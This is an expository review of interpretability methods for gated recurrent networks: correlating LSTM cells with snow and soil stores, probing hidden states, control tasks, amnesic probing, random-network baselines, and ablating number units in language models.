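A river's flow depends on water stored as snow, in the soil and underground. Conventional hydrological models track the amount in each store, and an LSTM that predicts flow from the weather might learn to do something similar in its memory cells. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with only ten units for each of two American river basins. In one basin, 56% of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, and in the other none did. Each network took 365 days of weather as input and predicted the flow on the last day.

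Neither basin had measurements of the stores, so Kratzert and colleagues compared the cells with the output of an established hydrological model. They displayed only correlations stronger than 0.5. Several cells in both basins passed that threshold for both upper and lower soil storage, and some cells in the snowy basin passed it for snow. They then examined the cell with the highest correlation with snow, which they called a "snow-cell". In the single year they plotted, precipitation raised its value and solar radiation lowered it, but only at temperatures around or below freezing.

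Seasonal data can easily pass a correlation threshold of 0.5. If two quantities follow smooth yearly waves, their correlation over a full year exceeds 0.5 whenever the lag between them is less than about two months. If negative correlations also count, two waves with a random lag pass the threshold two-thirds of the time. Temperature, one of the network's inputs, follows such a wave, so a cell could correlate with a seasonal water store without representing it. Cells also correlated more strongly with groundwater storage in the basin where groundwater contributed less to the river, which does not fit the hydrological interpretation and which Kratzert and colleagues could not explain.

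A different measurement in the same study is more convincing. It uses integrated gradients, an attribution method that accumulates gradients as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value, to estimate how many past days influenced each prediction. In the snowy basin, the estimate was 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, about the length of the winter. This suggests that the network used winter weather to predict the melt, but it doesn't show which cells carried the information.

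Picking the unit that best matches a property becomes a bigger problem as networks grow. If a researcher compares 512 unrelated units with a property on 20 independent observations, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.65. Thirteen years of daily river data contain almost 5,000 days, but far fewer independent observations of snow, which builds up and melts once a year. Choosing the cell on some years and testing it on others would guard against chance matches.

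Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, had a better reference because a simulator generated their data, so the amounts of snow and soil water were known exactly. Of their LSTM's 28 hidden features, they plotted those that correlated very highly with these amounts. Even so, they judged the agreement "not very high", and the snow feature declined much more gradually than the simulated snowpack. Giving the flow model predictions of both amounts reduced its typical error from 0.72 to 0.50 on the last 80 years of data. These predictions should have helped less if the plain LSTM had already tracked snow and soil water accurately.

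A network need not store snow in a single cell. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, therefore fitted a weighted sum of all 64 cell values to each store, using one LSTM for 669 catchments in Great Britain. The median correlation with estimated soil moisture was 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77 for four successively deeper layers. For snow it was 0.84, in the 33 catchments with enough snow to study. (The paper equates this with 84% of the variance, but the share is the square of the correlation, or about 71%.)

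To check that the match was specific to a place, Lees and colleagues paired the cell values of one catchment with the soil moisture of another. The correlations fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.68–0.76. Shifting the data by 180 days reduced them to 0.26–0.63. The researchers take both drops as evidence that the cells hold information specific to a catchment and a time. That is reasonable, but most of the correlation remained when the catchments were swapped, so much of it reflects weather and seasons that British catchments share.

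The inputs also contain much of the information needed to estimate soil moisture, which depends largely on how much rain has recently fallen and how much water has evaporated. The LSTM received daily precipitation and an estimate of potential evaporation, so a suitable comparison would be a running total of those inputs, without an LSTM. The reference data are uncertain too. When Lees and colleagues used satellite-based soil moisture instead, the median correlation was 0.64, and the two soil moisture products had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other.

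Some hydrologists have tried to design networks whose cells have a known physical meaning. In a mass-conserving LSTM, each cell holds an amount of water, the input gate divides incoming precipitation among the cells, and the output gate releases a share of what they hold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built a version that divides a snowy Colorado watershed into a grid, and trained it only on measurements from two stream gauges. It predicted flow at the outlet about as well as a conventional model. The water stored in its cells correlated with soil moisture, at up to 0.8, and more weakly with snow.

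One output channel was meant to represent water that leaves the system without reaching the river, mainly by evaporation. But its monthly values correlated above 0.9 with precipitation and only weakly or negatively with simulated evaporation. The losses peaked around February and almost disappeared in summer, when evaporation was high. The real snowpack kept growing until about April, so the network was discarding winter snow instead of storing it for the spring. A second version, which could also add water from outside, removed water in winter and added some back in spring. This apparently helped it reproduce the spring flow without holding the snow in memory.

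This result is important for the claim that gates explain a network's decisions, because the physical interpretation of the loss channel was wrong even though the output gate's arithmetic meaning was exact and the predictions were good. Tests of a model's behavior can expose similar problems without looking inside it. *HydroTuring* (2026) runs a series of physics tests on hydrological models. A flood-forecasting LSTM, run as an average catchment with some substitute inputs, passed five of the eleven tests that applied to it. In one failed test, which changed snowfall to rain, the model's runoff changed by 8.4% of the precipitation, above the 5% limit.

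### Market regimes in Mamba's selective gate

The most thorough check of a gate-based explanation comes from finance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for 50 large American companies. The network read 60 trading days at a time and predicted each stock's return over the next five days. They tested whether its internal values, including the selective gate, distinguished bull (rising), bear (falling) and sideways market regimes.

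Roy and colleagues had answered with an emphatic yes in an earlier version of the paper. They had used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. From these features they recovered the market regime with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. This score came from the hidden states, not the gates, but they also interpreted the gates. They claimed that layer 2 detected crises, with a mean gate value of 1.450 against 1.344, and followed trends, while layers 3 and 4 filtered noise. Between 497 and 512 of the 512 channels in a layer appeared to carry information about the regime.

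Finding the regimes inside the Mamba revealed little about what it had learned from predicting returns. A statistical model had assigned each day to a regime from four quantities: the return of the S&P 500, its recent volatility, the gap between long and short interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. The Mamba received some of these quantities, or closely related ones, as inputs, and it had a second output that was trained to predict the regime labels directly.

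Roy and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second output and without three of the overlapping inputs. They also used company lists that were valid at each date and tested an independent set of regime labels built from other indicators.

| Basis of the regime classification | F1, original labels | F1, independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained Mamba's hidden states | 0.398 | 0.343 |
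| Features of an untrained Mamba's hidden states | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Trained Mamba's hidden states, used directly | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |

On the original labels, logistic regression on the raw inputs did better than the features from inside the network. An untrained Mamba did nearly as well as the trained one. On the independent labels, every method was close to the random baseline of 0.315. The independent labels are the fairer test because recent volatility remained among the inputs even after the controls, so the original labels still overlapped with what the network received.

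The perfect score depended on both flaws, and F1 was only about 0.37 to 0.40 with either the overlapping inputs or the extra output alone. The earlier version had also passed several standard checks, including tests on later periods and on market crises, but these could not reveal the problem because the labels overlapped with the inputs in every period.

The explanation based on gate values also failed under the controls. The mean gate value in every layer and regime lay between 0.717 and 0.732, and bear and bull markets differed by at most 0.0075, or about one percent. In the first layer, the bear and bull means were 0.725 and 0.718. With those gate values, a state value that decays at a rate of 1 would keep 48.4% and 48.8% of its content, respectively. Roy and colleagues withdrew their claim that the layers divide the labor and called the remaining difference "economically negligible".

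Nearly all the channels seemed informative in the earlier analysis because it used a significance test on each channel, and with some 200,000 observations even a tiny difference can pass. Many of those observations were also not independent, since all the stocks share the same market regime on a given day. The corrected analysis measured how much of a gate's variation the regime accounts for, and found 6% to 17% for a layer's average gate value and about 3% for typical individual channels.

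Sudden changes in the gate did not reveal regime changes either. The best detector based on gate spikes detected 31% of the transitions, but only 2.4% of its alarms were correct, compared with 2.1% by chance. A few hidden-state features correlated with outside indicators, with a correlation of up to 0.79 for an index of financial stress. Roy and colleagues consider this a modest positive result, but add that the features may simply reflect the volatility of the inputs, which tends to rise in times of stress.

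The gate values may be uninformative because training barely changed them. In the paper's equations, a gate equals ln(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the layer's input, so the gate is 0.693 when z is zero. Random weights would spread z around zero and give an average gate value slightly above 0.693, similar to the observed values. Recording the gates of the untrained network would test this.

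A more basic limitation of the study is that the trained Mamba had no skill at predicting returns on new data. Its R² was -0.008, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. There is little reason to expect a network's gates to differ between markets if it has learned nothing useful from its inputs, so the result doesn't establish that selective gates are uninformative in models that work. The river models do predict well, so the same controls would be more informative there. Neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Lees and colleagues compared their models' cells with those of an untrained network, so it is still unknown how much of the match with snow and soil moisture comes from training.

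## Probing hidden states for stored information

Inspecting units one at a time can miss information that a network spreads over many of them. Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking*, trained a 50-unit LSTM on games, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that people played against a bot. The bot used one of three strategies for 40 rounds at a time: drawing its moves from fixed probabilities, playing the best reply to an opponent who did that, or playing the best reply to that reply. The LSTM learned to predict the bot's next move with 92% accuracy, excluding rounds when the bot deliberately moved at random. The training data did not label the strategies, and Stepanik saw no obvious sign of them in plots of single units, but a small classifier given all 50 hidden values at once identified the strategy in over 99%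 of test cases after a few rounds.

Such a classifier is called a probe. Lees and colleagues in effect used one when they fitted a weighted sum of 64 cells to soil moisture. Probes find information that inspection misses, but a probe can score highly for several reasons, and only some of them are informative about the network's decisions.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LSTM registers if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She takes the trained network, leaves its weights unchanged from then on, and runs it on sentences whose subjects she has labeled. At each word she records the hidden state h. She then trains a separate classifier to predict the label from h. The simplest kind is linear:

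```
p(plural) = σ(v · h + a)
```

Training adjusts only the weights v and the constant a. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

High probe accuracy means that a simple formula can recover the property from the state, but the rest of the network may not apply any such formula. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, as some GRUs do.

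### Testing hypotheses about a GRU's arithmetic

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used probes, called diagnostic classifiers, to find out how a GRU with 15 units does arithmetic. The GRU read expressions such as "(ten minus (five plus three))" one word at a time and predicted their value. It could do this in at least two ways. A recursive method works out each inner bracket separately and stores the outer results until it needs them. A cumulative method keeps one running total for the whole expression and tracks whether the next number should be added or subtracted. After the "3" in 5 - ((2 - 3) + 7), the recursive method holds -1 and the cumulative method holds 6.

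For each method, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these intermediate values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe detected whether the running total was in adding or subtracting mode. It was at least 98% accurate for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% accurate for nine.

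Comparing two hypotheses is more informative than a single accuracy figure, because they predict different values from the same states. The cumulative method was the better match, but it still differed from what the probes found. The total recovered by the probe drifted gradually, while the cumulative method's total stays constant and then jumps. The probes also did poorly on expressions that nest to the right, such as 5 - (2 - (3 + 4)), even though the cumulative method never has to recall an earlier mode in these. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative method.

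Two of the GRU's units changed sharply whenever the mode switched between adding and subtracting, but the output layer gave one of them hardly any weight. That unit could still have affected the answer through the recurrent connections, so its activity and output weight are not enough to determine whether the GRU used it.

The study did not probe the gates, and it explains why they are harder to probe than the hidden state. The output layer applies a linear map to the hidden state, so a linear probe is a natural choice for it. A gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, so it may need a more complex probe. But a more complex probe is more likely to compute features that the network never uses.

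### Subject number in an LSTM's states and gates

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed the gates of an existing language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, to study how it chooses between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest". The choice is difficult when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, stands between the subject and the verb, as "cars" does in "the owner of the cars". They trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences to predict the verb's number from each layer's hidden state, cell state and gates. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one.

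| Probed values | Layer 1, LSTM right | Layer 1, LSTM wrong | Layer 2, LSTM right | Layer 2, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

A probe can recover grammatical number from the second layer's forget gates alone with 86% accuracy, but this doesn't show that those gates play a role in handling it. The previous hidden state feeds every gate, so its information generally passes into the gates. Even 650 random mixtures of the hidden state would preserve much of that information. Stepanik could also decode the bot's strategy from the gates and called this "rather unsurprising" for the same reason. To show that a gate matters for agreement, one would have to show what it does to the stored number.

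The difference between sentences the LSTM got right and those it got wrong is more interesting, because it connects the probe's results to the LSTM's behavior. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate cell-state probe for each word position. In the sentences with wrong verbs, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the following word, before any attractor, and it fell below chance after the attractor. They interpret this as a loss of information, but the state may instead have taken on the attractor's number, since consistently below-chance accuracy on a question with two answers indicates a signal for the wrong answer.

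Giulianelli and colleagues also used the probes to change the LSTM's states. They paused the LSTM just after the subject and used the probes to predict the number from the hidden and cell states. They then adjusted the values in these states slightly to bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, and let the LSTM continue. On a standard agreement test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the same sentences, with random words of the same grammatical type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The changes had little effect on the LSTM's other predictions.

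People usually quote the first of these gains, but it amounts to only three more correct answers, because the test has just 41 original sentences. The second gain is better supported, at 18 more correct answers out of 369. The correction used the right answer, so it doesn't offer a way to build a better language model, but it shows that the direction found by the probe affects the choice of verb. The probe's accuracy alone could not show this. Researchers have since tested the effect more directly by switching off individual units that carry grammatical number.

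### Information that is present but unused

Without such an intervention, a probe may find information that the network stores but never uses. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) gives an example in which a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, predicts the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one.

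Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the objection by making a property useless during training. Their bidirectional LSTMs read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For one network, the researchers kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it decide. They trained another on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object. These are the results for the version that averages the hidden states over each sentence, where guessing would score 50%:

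| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, property useless in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, tense accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense was useful. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

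A probe may also learn much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model whose hidden states serve as word representations for other systems. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing which word had which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

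| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high score is weak evidence of what ELMo stores. The Basque probes had two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units, and may also owe part of their success to an ability to learn random labels.

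Selectivity also depends on the states being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network's states contain nothing about the random labels. If a word's identity is easy to read from the state, any probe will do better on the control task. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect in ELMo. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar.

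### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues responded to the objection by testing how a network behaves without a property. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, removed the directions it relied on from the states, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. Then they let the network continue from the altered states. If it needed the property, its predictions should get worse.

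Their network was BERT, a transformer that learns to predict words from their context. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, since removing almost anything from a state can hurt performance. With its states intact, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
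|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance.

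The large drops are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical role, for example, took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With the original removal method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions, and with both, targeted removal consistently did more damage than random removal. When they removed grammatical role, word accuracy was 79% with one of these methods and 87% with the other, compared with 9% when they repeated the original method. How important a property appears therefore depends heavily on the method used to remove it.

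Removal can also damage more than the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*) proved that a probe can rely on features that only correlate with a property, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then harms those other features. In their experiments, the repeated-probe method could lower the accuracy of a classifier that did not use the property. Elazar and colleagues had tried to check for this damage by giving the network the property's correct labels after removal. If accuracy recovers, restoring the property is enough to make up for the damage, but removal may still have erased other features.

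Finding no damage after erasing a property shows only that the later computation didn't need the property's linearly readable form at that point. The network may have used the property earlier, or may still hold it in a non-linear form. In an LSTM, erasing grammatical number from the hidden state leaves it in the cell state, and the next output gate can release it again. A fair test would have to clear both states and prevent later steps from restoring the information.

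### Probes on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can return plausible findings about untrained networks with random weights.

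The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is:

```
p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)
```

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes for sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. This is probably because even random vectors distinguish "wonderful" from "awful", so a probe can learn for itself which words are positive. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In another language model, the later layers passed a test for the locations of places, although the word vectors alone contained much of that information.

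The same thing happens in gated networks. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained bidirectional LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained Mamba in the study by Roy and colleagues is a similar reason for caution. Neither Stepanik's study of the game-playing LSTM nor the studies by Hupkes and colleagues and Giulianelli and colleagues included an untrained network for comparison. Giulianelli and colleagues need one less, because their correction changed the LSTM's predictions.

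*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar" because a network can learn to store a property without using it. It attributes the deeper difficulty to two kinds of ambiguity. The first is underspecification, which occurs when many explanations fit the same observations. Probes are prone to this. In the sentiment network, for example, many sets of units predicted sentiment well, so predicting well is not enough to identify the units that matter. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by using simpler probes, reduces this ambiguity.

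A behavior is overdetermined if the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce it. Suppose two groups of units both carry the subject's number to the verb. Switching off only one group doesn't change the behavior, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. More targeted interventions, such as switching off both groups together, can help, but simpler probes don't.

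### What a probe shows about one decision

A probe's accuracy is averaged over many sentences, so it doesn't explain a network's decision on any one of them. Giulianelli and colleagues give the example "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The LSTM slightly preferred the wrong verb, with a log-probability of -5.70 for "suggest" and -5.75 for "suggests". A well-controlled probe could show whether the state after "estimate" looked singular or plural, and how that changed with each later word. This could locate the point where the information went wrong. But the probe can make mistakes too, and even a correct reading wouldn't show that the LSTM's choice of verb depended on the information the probe found.

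The correction supplies that missing step. After the researchers moved the state at "estimate" slightly towards the singular, the score for "suggest" fell to -6.44 while "suggests" stayed almost unchanged at -5.69, so the LSTM now scored the right verb higher. This supports the claim that the LSTM would have chosen correctly if its state after the subject had been more clearly singular, which the experiment could have refuted. The experiment doesn't show which units or gates were responsible, because the correction changed the hidden and cell states of both layers at once.

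## Switching off units and overwriting states

Giulianelli and colleagues' correction changed too many values at once to show which units the LSTM's choice of verb depended on. Ablating units one at a time, by holding each at zero, tests this more directly. If many answers change, the network depended on that unit, given the rest of the network, but the size of the effect doesn't show what the unit contributed.

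### Two units for subject number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated all 1,300 units of the same English language model, one at a time. They built test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Ablating unit 776 or 988, both in the second layer, reduced accuracy more than ablating other units. In the table, "small" means a loss of less than 10 points.

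| Sentences like | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | small |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | small | 54.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small |
| the boy greets | 100% | small | small |
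| sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | small |

Guessing would score 50%, so removing one unit out of 1,300 left the model close to guessing on several of the hard sentence types. Sampling error on 600 sentences is about two percentage points, far too little to explain such drops, even though these were the two largest effects among 1,300 units. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 only on those with singular subjects. If ablation had merely disrupted the network, accuracy should have fallen on both.

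Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the gates and cell values of the two units, averaged over the sentences of each type. In "the boy near the cars greets", unit 988's forget gate is low and its input gate high at "boy", so the unit drops its old content and stores a negative value, its code for a singular subject. Over the next words, the forget gate stays high and preserves that value, while the input gate closes, so "cars" barely changes it. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value reaches the output layer. The unit's output weights for singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the stored value gives a positive number, which raises the score of "greets". Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

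The only exception to this scheme is just after the subject, where the input gate is lower but not yet shut. The researchers speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", in which the second noun determines the grammatical number.

This is the strongest evidence that the gates of a trained LSTM can do what their names suggest. It also shows what the unit's content stands for and how the output layer uses it, which gate values alone do not show.

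The study also partly explains why the gates open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted, from the hidden state, how many phrases of the sentence were still unfinished at each word. One of the units with the largest weights, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb and then drops abruptly, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Compared with other units, it has extremely positive connections to the number units' forget gates and extremely negative ones to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values and block input from new words.

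However, the first experiment included unit 1150 among its 1,300 units, and removing it alone did not reduce agreement accuracy to chance. The number units' gates presumably get similar signals from other units. Removing the whole group of syntax-related units lowered accuracy on most of the tests with an intervening noun, and did so more than removing random groups of the same size.

### From the units to their gates

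The case for readable gates depends more on the ablation than on the gate values. The researchers found the two number units by ablation and read their gates afterwards. The model produces 3,900 gate values per word, and only six belong to these units, so someone who started from the gate values would have had to pick out those six without knowing which units mattered.

Lakretz and colleagues also never changed a gate by itself. Holding a unit at zero removes the effects of its gates, its candidate and its stored value together, so they had to infer the role of any one gate from the equations and the plots. A direct test would force unit 988's input gate open at "cars" and change nothing else. If the account is right, the model should then choose "greet" more often.

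The task is also narrow. The templates use 20 nouns and 15 verbs and contain no relative clauses, apart from a few used to plot unit 1150. On sentences from real text, removing the plural unit still lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. The study also tests only the choice between two verb forms, whereas the same model predicts over a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

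### Backup units and wrong answers

Removing either number unit hardly affected short sentences such as "the boy greets", so the model must carry number in other units too. To find them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the units except these two. The probe decoded the subject's number correctly for a few words, but around "cars" its output switched to the opposite number. They identified ten further units in the second layer that carry the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

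Two such groups can mislead an experimenter. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group adds a score and the model outputs the singular verb if the total is above zero.

| Sentence | Long-range units | Short-range units | Total | Without long-range units | Without short-range units | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | +3 | +2 | +5 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| the boy near the cars greets | +3 | -2 | +1 | -2 | +3 | 0 |

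On the short sentence, removing either group leaves the answer correct, so the answer is overdetermined. On the longer sentence, the short-range units push towards the wrong verb, but removing them doesn't change the answer either. Their influence would show in the probabilities of the two verb forms but not in accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips. In the real model, unlike in the example, removing the ten short-range units alone lowered accuracy on short sentences.

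This competition also limits what the number units' gates can explain. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two units almost always held the right number, even when the model chose the wrong verb, and they suspected interference from the short-range units. If the model prefers "greet" after "the boy near the cars", the gates of unit 988 show it storing the singular subject, preserving it and releasing it on time. That would explain a preference for "greets", but it doesn't explain the model's error.

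### Italian models and nested sentences

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, looked for the same mechanism in Italian. They used one published LSTM and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing a single unit did not reduce any of the 20 models to chance accuracy. In the published model, removing the most important unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun.

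They then removed several units together, starting with those that had mattered most individually. For plural subjects, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, and every model reached chance with fewer than four removed. As they removed more units, up to ten, average accuracy fell to about 10%, because the models nearly always chose the singular verb. Accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects.

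A model that defaults to singular verbs can get a singular verb right without storing any information about the subject. In that case, no stored value explains the decision, even if the gates' activity looks orderly.

In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit showed the familiar pattern: its input gate opens at the subject and then closes, and its forget gate stays high until the verb. Seven of those models used one unit for both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Most of the models therefore share the mechanism, but the units and their codes differ, so a researcher has to repeat the search in each model. The same method also found a small set of units for grammatical gender. Removing three of them brought accuracy on gender agreement close to chance.

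The mechanism also led to a testable prediction. If a model can carry the grammatical number of only one noun over a long distance, it should have trouble with sentences that require two. In "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid", the model has to remember that "sons" is plural until it reaches "avoid", and that "girl" is singular until it reaches "loves". The long-range units already store the number of "sons" when the model reads "girl", so it should have trouble with "loves", even though "loves" is closer to its subject than "avoid" is.

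The published model behaved as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when that verb directly followed its subject, where the short-range units can help. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb, but they stayed slightly above chance. Correctly predicting which sentences a model will get wrong is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the gate plots it came from.

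Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gating encourages networks to store simple features in single units, because each gate acts on one unit and affects the others only indirectly. They did not test this, and the same LSTMs also spread short-range information about grammatical number over many units.

### Units with a clear meaning and units that matter

The number units are both readable and important, but the researchers searched for importance first. Others start from a unit that looks meaningful, such as Karpathy and colleagues' quote detector, and hope that it matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on image classifiers, none of them recurrent. They measured how strongly each unit favored one class of image:

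```
selectivity = (m_max - m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)
```

Here m_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

They then switched off the units and compared the damage with the selectivity scores. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was -0.428, so selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, selective units were no more important than others.

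Later work qualified this result. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a version that measures damage by the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy. Selectivity then had a significant but weak correlation with damage, with an absolute value of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Amjad and colleagues removed several units at once, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their results as suggesting that selectivity is mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes such conflicts to the reliance on removing units one at a time, which can be misleading when units are redundant.

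Morcos and colleagues looked only at classes, so they don't claim that their finding holds for units that respond to narrower features, but the short-range number units behave similarly. Each of the ten clearly signals the number of the last noun, yet ablating single units in the English model never impaired its performance on the short sentences. A clear meaning is therefore weak evidence that the model's performance depends on a unit.

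### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Two studies of LSTMs tried to predict which units matter without ablating them, then used ablation to check the predictions. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) used a technique from engineering to measure how single units respond to a sudden step in input and to a sine wave. They isolated each unit from a trained network, keeping only its own weights. They expected the units with the largest responses to contribute most to the network's decisions.

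Hasani and colleagues tested whether removing units with stronger responses causes more damage by removing single units from four networks of 128 units each. It tended to in the networks that classified handwritten digits and forecast carbon dioxide levels. In a network for stock prices, the prediction held mainly for a few units with extreme responses. In a network that predicted the structure of proteins, removing any one unit did about the same damage as removing any other. Hasani and colleagues read this as a sign that all units contributed equally, but redundancy among the units would produce the same result.

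The method is also limited for gated networks because it isolates a unit from the others in its layer, which all feed its gates in the full LSTM. Unit 988 would no longer receive the signal from unit 1150 that closes its input gate, so its response to a step would be weak evidence of what it does between "boy" and "greets".

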